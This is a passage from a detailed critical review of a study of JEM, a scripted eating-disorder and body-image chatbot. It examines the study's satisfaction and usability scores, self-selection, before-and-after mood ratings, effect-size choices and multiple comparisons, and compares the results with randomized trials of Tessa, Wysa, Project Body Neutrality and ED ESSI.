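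Six Australians wrote that they preferred a chatbot to a helpline. No Canadians wrote this, although NEDIC offers both. With so few comments, the difference may be due to chance.

Two of the three negative comments came from Australians who found it difficult to get to the information they wanted. The third came from a Canadian who thought the conversation was aimed at too young an audience. The team had aimed for wording that the youngest users could follow, and some adults were bound to find it childish.

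Only three of the 28 comments were complaints, but the comments leave out much of the dissatisfaction that appears elsewhere in the survey. Eighteen respondents said they had not found what they were looking for, and most did not explain what was missing. Those explanations would have been more useful for improving JEM than more praise for the character. Sharp and colleagues publish only theme counts and quote no comments, so readers cannot judge how warm the praise was.

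### How easy JEM was to use

The System Usability Scale is much older than the satisfaction question. Brooke (1995) explains in *SUS* that it began at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation, which needed a quick way to compare versions of its office software. Twenty employees rated two programs, one very easy to use and the other almost impossible, on 50 statements. Brooke kept the ten that drew the most extreme responses.

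People answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and even-numbered ones unfavourable, so that people have to read each one before answering. The score is the answer minus 1 for a favourable statement and 5 minus the answer for an unfavourable one. Each statement therefore scores from 0 to 4, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

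Here is how an invented JEM user might answer, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 2 | 1 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 1 | 4 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its parts fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
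| 8. It is cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **35** |

Her score is 35 × 2.5 = 87.5, close to the averages of 86.5 in Australia and 89.5 in Canada. She found JEM very easy to use, but lost most of her points on the first statement because she hopes she will not need an eating disorder chatbot often. Scores on this scale may therefore be slightly too low for products that people use only once or twice.

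JEM's usability score of 86.5 is well above the average of 68 that UXPA Magazine's *SUStisfied?* gives. MeasuringU, a usability research company, places scores of 84.1 and above in roughly the top 5% and grades them A+. The score is neither the percentage of people who found JEM easy to use nor a percentile rank. *SUStisfied?* explains that a product scoring 70, for example, does better than only about 56% of products.

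Health apps are a closer comparison. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, collected 117 published scores for 114 apps. The average was 76.6, but more than half the scores were for physical activity apps, which averaged 83.3. Without them, the average fell to 68.05, almost exactly the figure for software in general. The group most like JEM, which included apps for depression and suicide prevention, averaged 71.3. JEM scored about 15 to 18 points higher.

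Sharp and colleagues describe both of JEM's scores as "excellent" and cite Brooke's scale for the category, but Brooke did not label scores this way. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009) introduced the labels later, in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, after adding a question to nearly 1,000 surveys that asked people to choose an adjective for the product. MeasuringU's table uses "excellent" for scores from 80.8 to 84.0 and "best imaginable" for anything higher, so by that table "excellent" understates JEM's scores.

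The ranking is still uncertain. Hyzy and colleagues warn that researchers are more likely to publish good scores than bad ones, and most of the scores they collected came from groups of only 2 to 31 people. If publication bias has raised the benchmark, JEM's lead over a typical health app is larger than it looks.

More importantly, JEM scored higher than products tested in a laboratory partly because of who answered the questionnaire. Brooke designed the scale for people who had just spent between 20 minutes and an hour on test exercises without help. Many of them could be very frustrated by then, but they still filled in the questionnaire. Someone who gets frustrated with JEM can close the page, and her score is then not included in the average.

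JEM also requires little effort from its users, who mostly press buttons and read or watch what comes up. Simple formats tend to score well. In *Co-Created Digital Pretherapy Psychoeducation for Outpatients in Specialized Mental Health Care* (2026), a small Norwegian evaluation, patients gave the educational videos an average score of 83.7 and the larger health app that contained them 63.6. Simplicity is good design, so this doesn't make JEM's score less deserved, but a chatbot could be easy and pleasant to use without helping people.

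### How far the respondents represent JEM's users

Users completed about 1.8 surveys per 100 sessions in Australia and 8.1 per 100 in Canada, based on 6,862 Australian and 1,332 Canadian sessions in the same six months. The percentage of users who responded is unknown because a session is one conversation, one person may have several, and JEM cannot recognize returning users. If Australian users averaged two sessions each, for example, about 3.6% of them would have completed the survey.

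On any reasonable assumption, however, most Australian users did not answer the survey, and probably most Canadian users did not either. This matters because the respondents were not a random selection of users. They had to stay in the conversation, choose to give feedback and work through four sections without payment, and people who like a product are more likely to do all of that.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. The 600 who like it would rate it 80 and the 400 who don't would rate it 40, so the true average is 64. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second fill in the survey, it will get 30 satisfied responses and four dissatisfied ones, with an average rating of about 75. These numbers are invented, but 34 responses per 1,000 people is close to the 28 per 1,000 sessions that JEM received across both countries.

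Self-selection seems more likely to have raised JEM's ratings than lowered them, because the survey was inside the chatbot and a dissatisfied user's easiest response was to leave. The people who abandoned the survey may also have been less satisfied, and their answers are not in the results. Self-selection can also lower ratings. Annoyed customers often write reviews to warn others, and a user who gets her answer in one minute may leave happy without looking at the survey.

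Canada had more than four times as many surveys per session as Australia, and its ratings were slightly higher. This is mildly reassuring, since we might expect lower ratings from the broader Canadian response if Australia's were high only because a few enthusiasts had answered. But Australians may have returned to the chatbot more often, in which case the share of people who answered could be similar in both countries. Satisfied users may also be the main ones to answer in both countries, whatever the response rate.

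Judging by their scores, the Canadian users who answered the survey did not seem to mind that JEM was scripted. ChatGPT had been public for almost two years by September 2024, and people who were used to it might have found a scripted chatbot clumsy. Users who did may have gone back to ChatGPT without answering the survey.

Sharp and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the countries in any survey result. Samples of about 100 can be too small to detect fairly large differences, so the countries may still have differed. For example, 71.3% of Canadian respondents and 64.8% of Australian respondents intended to seek more support. Even if both groups were random samples, the figure for all Canadian users could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points lower than the figure for all Australian users to about 19 points higher.

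It would have helped a great deal if JEM had shown a single rating question to one in ten users, chosen at random, shortly after they started. Some would have ignored it, but the researchers would have known how many people saw it and could have compared the early ratings with those in the full survey.

### The case for studying JEM in public use

Sharp and colleagues argue for evaluating a chatbot among the public partly because trials are artificial. They add that its users may be more varied than trial volunteers. Researchers may also get a better idea of how long people keep using it, because users start and stop when they choose rather than on a study schedule. Sharp and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks, including self-selection and the lack of a comparison group.

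The point about artificiality is strong because trials usually pay or remind people to finish a programme, and a chatbot that works under those conditions may go unused on a public website. JEM's session counts show that people found and used it without such encouragement.

The other two arguments apply less well to JEM. The people who answered the survey were mostly young women, though JEM's users as a whole may have been varied. The study could not measure how long people kept using the chatbot, because it cannot link one session to another.

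Sharp and colleagues cite a real-world study that went further than JEM's, an evaluation of the mental health chatbot app Wysa with 129 voluntary users. Depression symptoms improved more in people who used the app a lot than in those who used it less. About 68% found the app helpful. Comparing heavy and light users has its own weakness, since people who are already feeling better may be more willing to keep using an app, but JEM's anonymous design rules out even this comparison. The team gave up evidence to protect privacy, which is defensible for a chatbot on such a sensitive subject.

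### Ownership, funding and access to the data

The paper discloses that Sharp owns JEM and its registered trademark and is a section editor at *JMIR Mental Health*, a sister journal of the one that published the paper. The other three authors declare no conflicts of interest, although Hu worked on the software and Marini and Tam work for NEDIC. This is not unusual for a first evaluation of a new product, since often only the people who built it have the data and motivation to study it. But it means that nobody independent of JEM designed the survey, sorted the comments or analysed the results.

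The authors declare that they received no financial support for the research, but the chatbot itself did have some. UHN describes JEM as part of an expansion of NEDIC's services supported by a $2 million gift from the Slaight Family Foundation.

Other researchers cannot download the survey data. Sharp and colleagues say their ethics approval requires them to keep it confidential, and they direct questions to Sharp, the corresponding author. Confidentiality is a reasonable concern even in an anonymous survey. The Australian sample includes only one transgender man, for instance, and someone who knew he had used JEM might recognize his answers. The team could reduce this risk by sharing only the ratings, without demographic details, or by letting an outside statistician check the analysis under a confidentiality agreement.

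There is limited time for such a check. NEDIC tells users that only Sharp has access to the survey system and that the data will be deleted after five years, which would be 2029 or 2030 for the Canadian responses. If the same rule applies in Australia, the first responses there will be deleted in 2028.

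## Mood and body image ratings before and after JEM's short exercises

In surveys separate from JEM's feedback survey, people rated how they felt just before and just after one of the chatbot's exercises. These ratings are the main evidence from public use on whether JEM makes people feel better. Most of the ratings improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement JEM caused.

### Seven sliders, one exercise, seven sliders again

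Each of JEM's ten microinterventions came with an optional "Skill Survey". Users who chose to take it gave their consent and then made seven ratings on visual analogue scales, using sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). They rated their mood (how happy, confident, anxious and depressed they felt) and their body image (how physically attractive they felt, how satisfied they were with their body size, and how satisfied they were with their body shape). They were then told to do the exercise in JEM and come straight back to repeat the ratings.

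There was no back button, so people could not look up their first answers, but many probably remembered roughly where they had put each slider a few minutes earlier.

Sharp and colleagues used single sliders because they are quick. They cite earlier research in which such ratings detected short-term changes in mood and body satisfaction, so the ratings suit an exercise of under five minutes. But the "depressed" slider measures a passing feeling and cannot show whether someone has clinical depression.

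The researchers analysed only exercises with at least 34 completed surveys, about the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate change. Four of the ten exercises qualified. "Managing unhelpful thoughts" combines CBT and ACT, "Managing emotions" uses ACT, and "Challenging beauty" and "Feeling worthy" use CBT. The other six have no results, either because few people tried them or because few of those who did completed the survey.

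Users completed 519 surveys across the four exercises, 266 in Australia and 253 in Canada. This was about four surveys per 100 sessions in Australia and 19 per 100 in Canada, although one person could complete several. More than half of the surveys were for "Managing unhelpful thoughts". The surveys had no questions about age or gender, so it is unclear whether these respondents resembled the mostly young women who filled in the feedback survey.

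### What changed

The table gives the average rating before and after each exercise for five of the seven sliders. The *d* column gives the size of the change as Cohen's d, which is explained below. A minus sign means the rating fell, which is an improvement for anxiety and depression.

| | Australia: before → after | *d* | Canada: before → after | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Managing unhelpful thoughts** (146 and 130 surveys) | | | | |
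| Happy | 28.9 → 29.4 | 0.03 | 29.7 → 29.2 | −0.03 |
| Confident | 20.0 → 23.4 | 0.20 | 20.5 → 23.0 | 0.16 |
| Anxious | 63.0 → 53.9 | −0.45 | 64.1 → 54.4 | −0.53 |
| Depressed | 50.4 → 45.3 | −0.25 | 51.2 → 45.7 | −0.29 |
| Satisfied with body size | 17.8 → 20.4 | 0.20 | 18.3 → 20.0 | 0.15 |
| **Managing emotions** (34 and 44 surveys) | | | | |
| Happy | 36.6 → 38.3 | 0.14 | 35.5 → 38.9 | 0.22 |
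| Confident | 24.2 → 26.0 | 0.12 | 23.6 → 27.3 | 0.22 |
| Anxious | 65.6 → 56.2 | −0.38 | 64.5 → 53.7 | −0.43 |
| Depressed | 48.8 → 34.1 | −0.78 | 48.4 → 31.9 | −0.79 |
| Satisfied with body size | 13.1 → 17.7 | 0.43 | 13.1 → 18.1 | 0.51 |
| **Challenging beauty** (50 and 40 surveys) | | | | |
| Happy | 40.5 → 43.6 | 0.15 | 38.8 → 41.5 | 0.13 |
| Confident | 23.5 → 33.6 | 0.47 | 25.2 → 32.2 | 0.38 |
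| Anxious | 59.4 → 47.7 | −0.44 | 60.5 → 52.9 | −0.32 |
| Depressed | 46.7 → 40.4 | −0.31 | 49.2 → 43.7 | −0.25 |
| Satisfied with body size | 20.6 → 27.6 | 0.33 | 21.2 → 26.3 | 0.26 |
| **Feeling worthy** (36 and 39 surveys) | | | | |
| Happy | 28.4 → 31.9 | 0.15 | 24.3 → 31.0 | 0.23 |
| Confident | 17.4 → 28.2 | 0.46 | 14.5 → 28.3 | 0.50 |
| Anxious | 63.5 → 51.2 | −0.37 | 65.4 → 55.1 | −0.27 |
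| Depressed | 61.1 → 58.4 | −0.10 | 59.5 → 58.4 | −0.03 |
| Satisfied with body size | 8.9 → 16.8 | 0.40 | 7.8 → 19.2 | 0.45 |

JEM reached many people who were already anxious and unhappy with their bodies. Before each exercise, average anxiety was around 60 or higher, and average satisfaction with body size was no more than 21.2 out of 100. Satisfaction with body size was still low afterwards, and the highest average after any exercise was 27.6.

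Of the 56 average ratings in the full results (seven ratings for each of four exercises in two countries), 55 improved. The exception was happiness after "Managing unhelpful thoughts" in Canada, which fell by half a point. The biggest change was in feeling depressed after "Managing emotions", which fell by about 15 points in Australia and 16 or 17 in Canada. Anxiety fell by roughly 8 to 12 points after each exercise.

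Happiness ratings changed little, rising by less than four points in six of the eight groups and by nearly seven in the Canadian "Feeling worthy" group. Sharp and colleagues suggest that such short exercises are meant to reduce distress and unhelpful thinking, which does not necessarily make people happy straight away. They add that earlier research on digital programmes also found it easier to reduce bad feelings than to increase good ones. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results and had not predicted which ratings would rise or fall.

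The results for "Feeling worthy" were different. Users' confidence ratings rose by 11 points in Australia and 14 in Canada, and their ratings of physical attractiveness rose by 9 and 12. But their depression ratings, which were the highest of any group at the start, barely changed.

People picked their own exercises, so those who chose "Managing emotions" may have differed from the start from those who chose "Feeling worthy". Someone whose low mood comes from a bad afternoon may recover more easily than someone who has felt worthless for years, whichever exercise each does. The ratings therefore don't establish that "Managing emotions" is the better choice for someone who feels depressed.

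### Cohen's d, and which standard deviation to use

Whether a fall of 15 points is large depends partly on how much the ratings vary. Cohen's d accounts for this variation by dividing the difference between two averages by a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

The effect size, d, for before-and-after ratings can vary greatly depending on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. Suppose four people rate how depressed they feel at 20, 40, 60 and 80 before an exercise, and at 16, 35, 55 and 74 afterwards. The average falls by 5 points. The raw scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, because the people differ a lot from one another, and dividing by it gives a d of 0.2. But they all improved by nearly the same amount, so the standard deviation of their changes is only 0.8 points, and dividing by that gives a d of about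 6.

Sharp and colleagues do not say which standard deviation they used to calculate effect sizes, but their figures are consistent with the standard deviation of the change in ratings. In Australia, ratings of feeling depressed fell by 14.7 points after "Managing emotions", with a standard deviation of 29.9 before the exercise and 24.5 after it. Dividing the fall by the average of these two standard deviations gives an effect size of about 0.54, well below the published 0.78. An effect size of 0.78 requires a standard deviation of about 19, which is plausible for the change in ratings.

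The next table shows how much the choice matters. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations and does not appear in the paper. Both columns omit minus signs.

| Change | Published *d* | *d* using the average spread of the raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, Managing emotions, Australia | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Depressed, Managing emotions, Canada | 0.79 | 0.64 |
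| Anxious, Managing unhelpful thoughts, Canada | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Satisfied with body size, Managing emotions, Canada | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Confident, Feeling worthy, Canada | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Most of these values shrink, and the gain in satisfaction with body size goes from moderate to small. The value for confidence after "Feeling worthy" increases because people's changes varied so much. Some must have gained a lot of confidence while others gained little or lost some. This becomes the largest change in the table on this measure, so which exercise had the biggest result depends on the formula.

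Both versions of the effect size are legitimate. The published one measures how consistently people's ratings changed, while the other measures how much they changed relative to the differences between people. The second is usually closer to what randomized trials report, so it is better for comparing JEM with a trial. Sharp and colleagues describe their effects as ranging from very small to large, but the largest published value, 0.79, is just below the usual threshold for a large effect.

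Averages can also hide people who felt worse. Sharp and colleagues do not report how many did, but the published effect sizes (d) allow a rough estimate. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one in five Australthen participants would have felt more depressed after "Managing emotions", and about a third would have felt more anxious after "Managing unhelpful thoughts". Some of these increases would be ordinary variation in where people put a slider. It would still be useful to know whether anyone became much more distressed, because an exercise that asks people to think about their bodies could upset some of them.

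### Why ratings can improve without help from JEM

Because JEM's study had no comparison group, it cannot rule out several other explanations for the improvement.

One is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones. People are more likely to open a chatbot about body image when they feel worse than usual. Suppose a girl's anxiety is normally about 50, and it jumps to 80 when a friend posts an unflattering photo of her. She opens JEM, does an exercise and rates her anxiety at 70. It might have fallen to 70 without the exercise, as the shock wore off.

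The short gap between ratings weakens this explanation, because a bad mood often lasts longer than five minutes. The explanation also fits the happiness ratings poorly, because people started with low happiness as well as high anxiety. If they were recovering from a bad moment, we might expect both to improve.

Rating their mood and body image may also have changed how people rated them later. *Not just spontaneous remission*, a 2026 review of why symptoms ease before treatment, describes research in which people rated their negative emotions as less negative when they repeated the ratings. The researchers suspected that rating emotions made people pay more attention to them. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, another 2026 review, describes "initial elevation", in which people's first ratings in a study are higher than later ones for no apparent reason. One set of four studies found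 small to medium effects of this kind for negative feelings, though the review notes some competing evidence.

Initial elevation would fit much of JEM's pattern, in which anxiety and depression fell while happiness barely changed. It would not explain why confidence rose so much after "Feeling worthy". It is also unclear whether the effect is as strong when the two ratings are only minutes apart.

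Respondents could also guess what the researchers hoped to find, because they had read about the study, knew the exercise was supposed to help and then saw the same sliders again. Some may have moved the sliders a little out of politeness, or because expecting to feel better made them feel better.

Sharp and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that the changes were uneven across ratings and exercises. This is a fair point against the idea that people simply moved every slider in the direction they thought would please the researchers, since they would presumably have reported more happiness as well.

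But expectations can also differ between exercises. The title "Managing emotions" suggests that difficult emotions will ease, and the largest change after that exercise was in feeling depressed. The title "Feeling worthy" suggests that people will think better of themselves, and users reported feeling more confident and attractive after that exercise but hardly any less depressed. We would expect this pattern if the exercises worked as designed, but also if the titles influenced how users rated themselves.

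Finally, the benefit might be real but have little to do with the therapy techniques. Reading something friendly for four minutes is a break from whatever was upsetting the person. A user who feels better may not care whether ACT or the break helped, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for JEM, since a pleasant video might help just as much.

### People who stopped and people who came back

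Between 70% and 75% of those who started an exercise survey finished it. Sharp and colleagues analysed only completed surveys, so the results exclude anyone who found an exercise upsetting and closed the page.

A rough calculation shows how much dropout could affect these averages. Suppose 100 people start the survey for "Managing unhelpful thoughts", and the 72 who finish report an average fall in anxiety of 9 points. If the other 28 felt no change, the average fall for all 100 would be about 6.5 points. To cancel out the fall, those 28 would have to become 23 points more anxious on average, which seems unlikely. Smaller changes could be cancelled out more easily. For example, an average gain of 2.6 points in satisfaction with body size would disappear if satisfaction fell by an average of about 7 points among the people who left.

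The 519 surveys also came from an unknown number of people, since anonymous users could do several exercises or repeat one. Someone who found an exercise soothing was more likely to come back and report another improvement. Repeat respondents would also make the results look more precise than they are, because several surveys from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

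The researchers also could not confirm that everyone had done the exercise properly, because they relied on respondents to finish it before returning to the second set of sliders. Some may have skipped ahead, which would probably make a useful exercise look less effective than it is.

These problems come on top of self-selection, which affects these surveys as it does the feedback survey.

### Fifty-six comparisons

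The full results give a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for each average change. Even if none of the 56 ratings had truly changed, we would expect about three of these intervals to exclude zero by chance, which would make them look like real changes.

In fact, 29 of them do. The seven ratings come from the same people, so chance results can occur together, but chance is still unlikely to explain so many changes in the same direction.

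Chance is a better explanation for some of the individual results. Sharp and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. They argue that their study was exploratory and that a correction might have hidden results worth following up, and they cite Perneger's 1998 article *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*. The Bonferroni method, the simplest correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here would leave about 0.09%.

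By a rough calculation from the published values, the only changes that would pass this strict test are the falls in anxiety after "Managing unhelpful thoughts" and in depression after "Managing emotions", each in both countries. The test is stricter than necessary when the ratings are related, so failing it doesn't show that the other changes were due to chance. But a trial of JEM should probably start with these two results.

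Correcting for multiple comparisons only guards against chance findings. If everyone's anxiety fell because they had been sitting quietly for four minutes, the result would still be significant after the strictest correction, but it would not be evidence that JEM had any effect.

### Two details in the published results

One confidence interval looks like a misprint. The journal's web page and the PDF both give a d of −0.03 with an interval from −0.35 to 0.03 for feeling depressed after "Feeling worthy" in Canada. The interval should be roughly symmetric around d, so an upper limit near 0.29 would make more sense. The interval for anxiety after "Managing unhelpful thoughts" in Australia is also slightly lopsided. Neither affects the conclusions, because the first interval includes zero with either upper limit and the second excludes zero by a wide margin.

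The two countries' starting averages are also closer than those of separate samples usually are. Seven ratings for each of four exercises give 28 pairs of averages. Based on the published figures, all 28 pairs differ by less than 0.9 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce), and 25 differ by no more than 0.4 standard errors. For unrelated ratings from two samples of the same population, we would expect about 18 pairs within 0.9 standard errors and about nine within 0.4. However, the seven ratings for each exercise are related because the same people gave them, so a close match on one makes a close match on the others more likely. Sharp and colleagues describe the results in the two countries as broadly similar and do not comment on how close the starting averages are.

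### How the wording changed before publication

Sharp and colleagues made stronger claims in the abstract they submitted in January 2026 than in the published paper. They wrote that, in general, each exercise "yielded significant reductions" in anxiety and depression, and that JEM "yielded improvements in mood and body image satisfaction", wording that implies JEM caused the changes.

The published abstract instead reports "immediate within-session differences" in respondents' ratings after the exercises, and it leaves out the P values, which measure how surprising a result would be if nothing had really changed. The discussion adds that these differences should not be taken as evidence of a causal or lasting effect.

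The published abstract's wording is also more accurate about effect sizes. The submitted abstract gave a range of 0.25 to 0.79 for depression, which leaves out "Feeling worthy", where the published values are only 0.10 and 0.03. Readers could easily have thought that all four exercises eased depression. The published abstract gives a single range, from very small to large, for all the mood and body image ratings together.

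Sharp and colleagues describe other people's results less carefully. They write in their introduction that a short course from the Tessa chatbot "improved body image", although that study, too, only compared ratings before and after the course.

### Tessa's short course and Wysa

The Tessa course is the closest comparison to JEM's exercises. In *Evaluating change in body image concerns following a single session digital intervention* (2023), Nemesure, Park and colleagues offered it over two months to people who had searched a social media platform for terms related to eating disorders. They adapted it from a longer chat-based programme that had reduced concerns about weight and shape in a randomized trial.

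The 525 people who completed Tessa's course rated their body image satisfaction on one question before and after it, and their ratings improved (d = 0.54). Their motivation to change their body image also improved (d = 0.28). JEM's published effect sizes for satisfaction with body size range from 0.15 to 0.51, so Tessa's 0.54 is slightly higher than JEM's best result.

The medical database PubMed labels this study a randomized controlled trial, which is misleading. The earlier study of the longer programme was a randomized trial, but the result for the short course comes from before-and-after ratings. With 525 people in a single analysis, chance is an unlikely explanation for the change in ratings. But a large sample doesn't rule out regression to the mean or the effect of participants' expectations. People who have just searched for eating disorder content may well be feeling worse than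 usual, so their ratings could improve even without the exercises.

Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian's (2018) study of the Wysa app, *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*, is a more useful comparison because the researchers tried to deal with regression to the mean. They included only people with the highest possible score on a two-question depression screen. Participants also completed a nine-question scale, scored from 0 to 27, when they joined and again at least two weeks later.

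Selecting people for their very high scores almost guarantees some regression to the mean. A few will have scored high partly because of how they happened to answer that day, and they will tend to score lower next time even if nothing has changed. JEM's surveys avoid this source of regression because nobody needed a particular score to take part.

Researchers compared 108 people who had used Wysa between two questionnaires with 21 who had opened it only on the days they answered them. Depression scores fell by 5.84 points in the first group and 3.52 in the second, so the second group improved about 60% as much as the first. The app would have looked much more effective if the researchers had reported only the first group.

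Even the remaining difference of 2.3 points may not be due to Wysa, since people chose how much to use it and the comparison group had only 21 people. The difference was statistically significant among users with the highest screening score, but not when Inkster and colleagues included people with slightly lower scores. They suggest that Wysa may work best for people with more severe symptoms. That is possible, but the pattern could also mean the result is fragile.

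In a later trial, *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) recruited people in London who had been referred for talking therapy on the National Health Service, and randomly assigned some of them to be offered Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 2.62 points in the Wysa group and 2.59 in the other group. A before-and-after study of the Wysa group alone could have attributed the 2.62-point fall to Wysa.

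These results don't show that Wysa is useless, because they are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or some harm. The researchers wanted 480 participants, but they randomized 76 and had final results for only 46. Both groups also received ordinary care, including an average of nearly six therapy sessions, which may explain much of the improvement.

### A body image programme with and without a comparison group

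Project Body Neutrality, an online single-session intervention for teenagers, best illustrates what JEM's results might mean. Like JEM, it uses short written activities to change how people think about their bodies, though it isn't a chatbot. It encourages them to care less about how their bodies look and to appreciate what their bodies can do.

Its developers first tested it in a pilot without a comparison group, which produced evidence much like the current evidence for JEM. The 75 participants, aged 13 to 17, reported medium to large improvements in hopelessness, body dissatisfaction and appreciation of what their bodies could do.

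Smith, Ahuvia and colleagues (2025) followed this with *Randomized trial of a digital single-session intervention for body image and mood*, a trial of 218 LGBTQ+ adolescents with concerns about their body image and mood. They randomly assigned each adolescent to Project Body Neutrality or to a similar-looking programme that encouraged participants to share their feelings with people close to them.

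Both groups felt better immediately afterwards, but the Project Body Neutrality group improved more, by 0.66 standard deviations for body satisfaction and 0.49 for hopelessness. This is encouraging for JEM because it shows that a short digital exercise can improve how teenagers feel about their bodies more than a plausible alternative does, at least for a few minutes. But Project Body Neutrality took about 25 minutes on average, while each of JEM's exercises takes less than five.

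Three months later, the Project Body Neutrality group's extra improvement was no longer statistically significant. Depression symptoms had fallen by a d of 0.78 in that group and 0.81 in the comparison group. Eating disorder symptoms had fallen by 0.65 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the comparison group, the researchers might well have credited their programme with the large and lasting drop in depression.

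The three-month results are less certain than the immediate ones because only 119 of the 218 participants completed the follow-up, and Smith and colleagues had to estimate the missing scores. An exploratory analysis suggested that the programme reduced eating disorder symptoms in participants who started below the clinical threshold. If that result holds up, programmes like this may be more useful for prevention than for people who are already ill.

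### What JEM could measure next

JEM's study collected the second set of ratings straight after the exercise and had no later follow-up, so it is unknown whether anyone still felt better that evening. The early benefit of ED ESSI, the team's chatbot for people on waiting lists, later faded. Feeling better for a few minutes can still be worthwhile, particularly for someone about to skip a meal or cancel plans with friends. But the case for preventing eating disorders by improving body image depends on changes that last, or that people can bring back when they need them.

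The study also did not measure bingeing, food restriction or any other symptom of an eating disorder. Someone can feel less anxious after an exercise without eating any differently. The omission is serious because more than half of the people who filled in the feedback survey thought they might have an eating disorder.

Sharp and colleagues call for longer studies, and for designs that combine public use with a comparison group. Adding a comparison group could be fairly simple. When someone agrees to take a Skill Survey, JEM could randomly show either the exercise or a neutral page that takes just as long to read, then offer the exercise to those who got the page. Users could stay anonymous, since the software would need to store the assignment for only a few minutes. JEM collected 276 surveys for "Managing unhelpful thoughts" in two six-month periods, enough for a reasonable first test of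 whether the exercise reduces anxiety more than a short rest does.

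## Randomized trials of similar chatbots

Nobody has published a randomized trial of JEM, but researchers have run such trials of at least five other chatbots for eating disorders or body image. One of them, ED ESSI, comes from JEM's lead developer. Most of these trials found a benefit, usually a small one.

### What a comparison group adds

A randomized trial estimates a chatbot's effect by comparing its users with a group that doesn't use it, so the result depends on what that group gets instead. People on a waiting list get only questionnaires, so the difference between the groups includes the effects of attention and of expecting to feel better. If the comparison group reads web pages on the same topics, the difference shows what the chatbot adds beyond the information. The same chatbot could therefore look much more effective when compared with a waiting list than with a good website.

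| Chatbot | Participants | What they used | Comparison | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED ESSI | 60 Australians waiting for eating disorder treatment | One scripted 30-minute session | Web pages on the same topics | 3 months |
| Tessa | 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder | Eight scripted conversations of about 10 minutes | Waiting list | 6 months |
| Topity | 1,715 Brazilians aged 13 to 18 | Scripted exercises of 5 to 10 minutes, over three days | Questionnaires only | 1 month |
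| Alex | 205 people who screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment | Up to four chatbot components | Versions without each component | 14 weeks |
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | A generative chatbot for four weeks, then optional use for four more | Waiting list | 8 weeks |

### ED ESSI against web pages

*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 60 people recruited from psychology clinics around Australia between September 2023 and September 2024. All had a doctor's referral for eating disorder treatment. They were 16 to 60 years old, with an average age of about 31, and 50 were women. The most common diagnosis was an "other specified" eating disorder (22 people), followed by bulimia (17) and anorexia (10). More than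 half had been in treatment before. The trial excluded people whose doctors considered them at high medical or psychiatric risk.

Thirty people used ED ESSI once. The other thirty got links to public information sheets on the same main topics: what starvation does to the body and mind, how dieting keeps an eating disorder going, and why regular eating helps. The sheets took about half an hour to read, the same time as the chatbot session. The comparison was demanding, and it was realistic because Australian clinics often send such information to people on their waiting lists.

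The main outcome was the score on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which has 28 questions about the past 28 days and is scored from 0 to 6. A score of 3 or more is one of the criteria for Australia's specialized treatment plans. In the table, lower scores are better, and the P value is for the comparison between the two groups over the whole three months.

| Outcome (range) | Chatbot: start → 1 month → 3 months | Web pages: start → 1 month → 3 months | P |
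|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder symptoms (0 to 6) | 4.0 → 3.5 → 3.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 → 3.7 | .003 |
| Harm to daily life (0 to 48) | 33.6 → 27.9 → 23.6 | 34.7 → 33.9 → 29.6 | .008 |
| Anxiety (0 to 42) | 16.8 → 13.1 → 11.6 | 17.8 → 17.3 → 16.0 | .040 |
| Depression (0 to 42) | 19.0 → 17.4 → 15.4 | 20.2 → 19.2 → 18.7 | .251 |
| Stress (0 to 42) | 21.6 → 20.0 → 18.8 | 22.2 → 22.2 → 20.5 | .575 |

Eating disorder symptoms fell by 0.9 points in the chatbot group and 0.3 in the web page group. The 0.6-point gap at three months is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a single half-hour session. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. A rough calculation from the three-month averages alone gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.2 points. The published analysis also uses everyone's earlier scores, so it gives stronger evidence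 of some benefit.

The one-month results are the easiest to interpret. By then 15 people in the chatbot group and 14 in the web page group had started treatment, so treatment is unlikely to explain why symptoms had fallen by 0.5 points in one group and 0.1 in the other. By three months, more of the chatbot group were seeing a psychologist, which may explain some of their further improvement.

It is less clear which part of ED ESSI helped. The web pages covered the same topics, but the chatbot also assessed people's symptoms and led them through activities. The researchers could check whether people had logged in to the chatbot, whereas people in the web page group only had to confirm by email that they had finished. If some of them skimmed the pages, part of ED ESSI's benefit may be that it got people to pay attention, which would still be an advantage over a website.

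### The depression result

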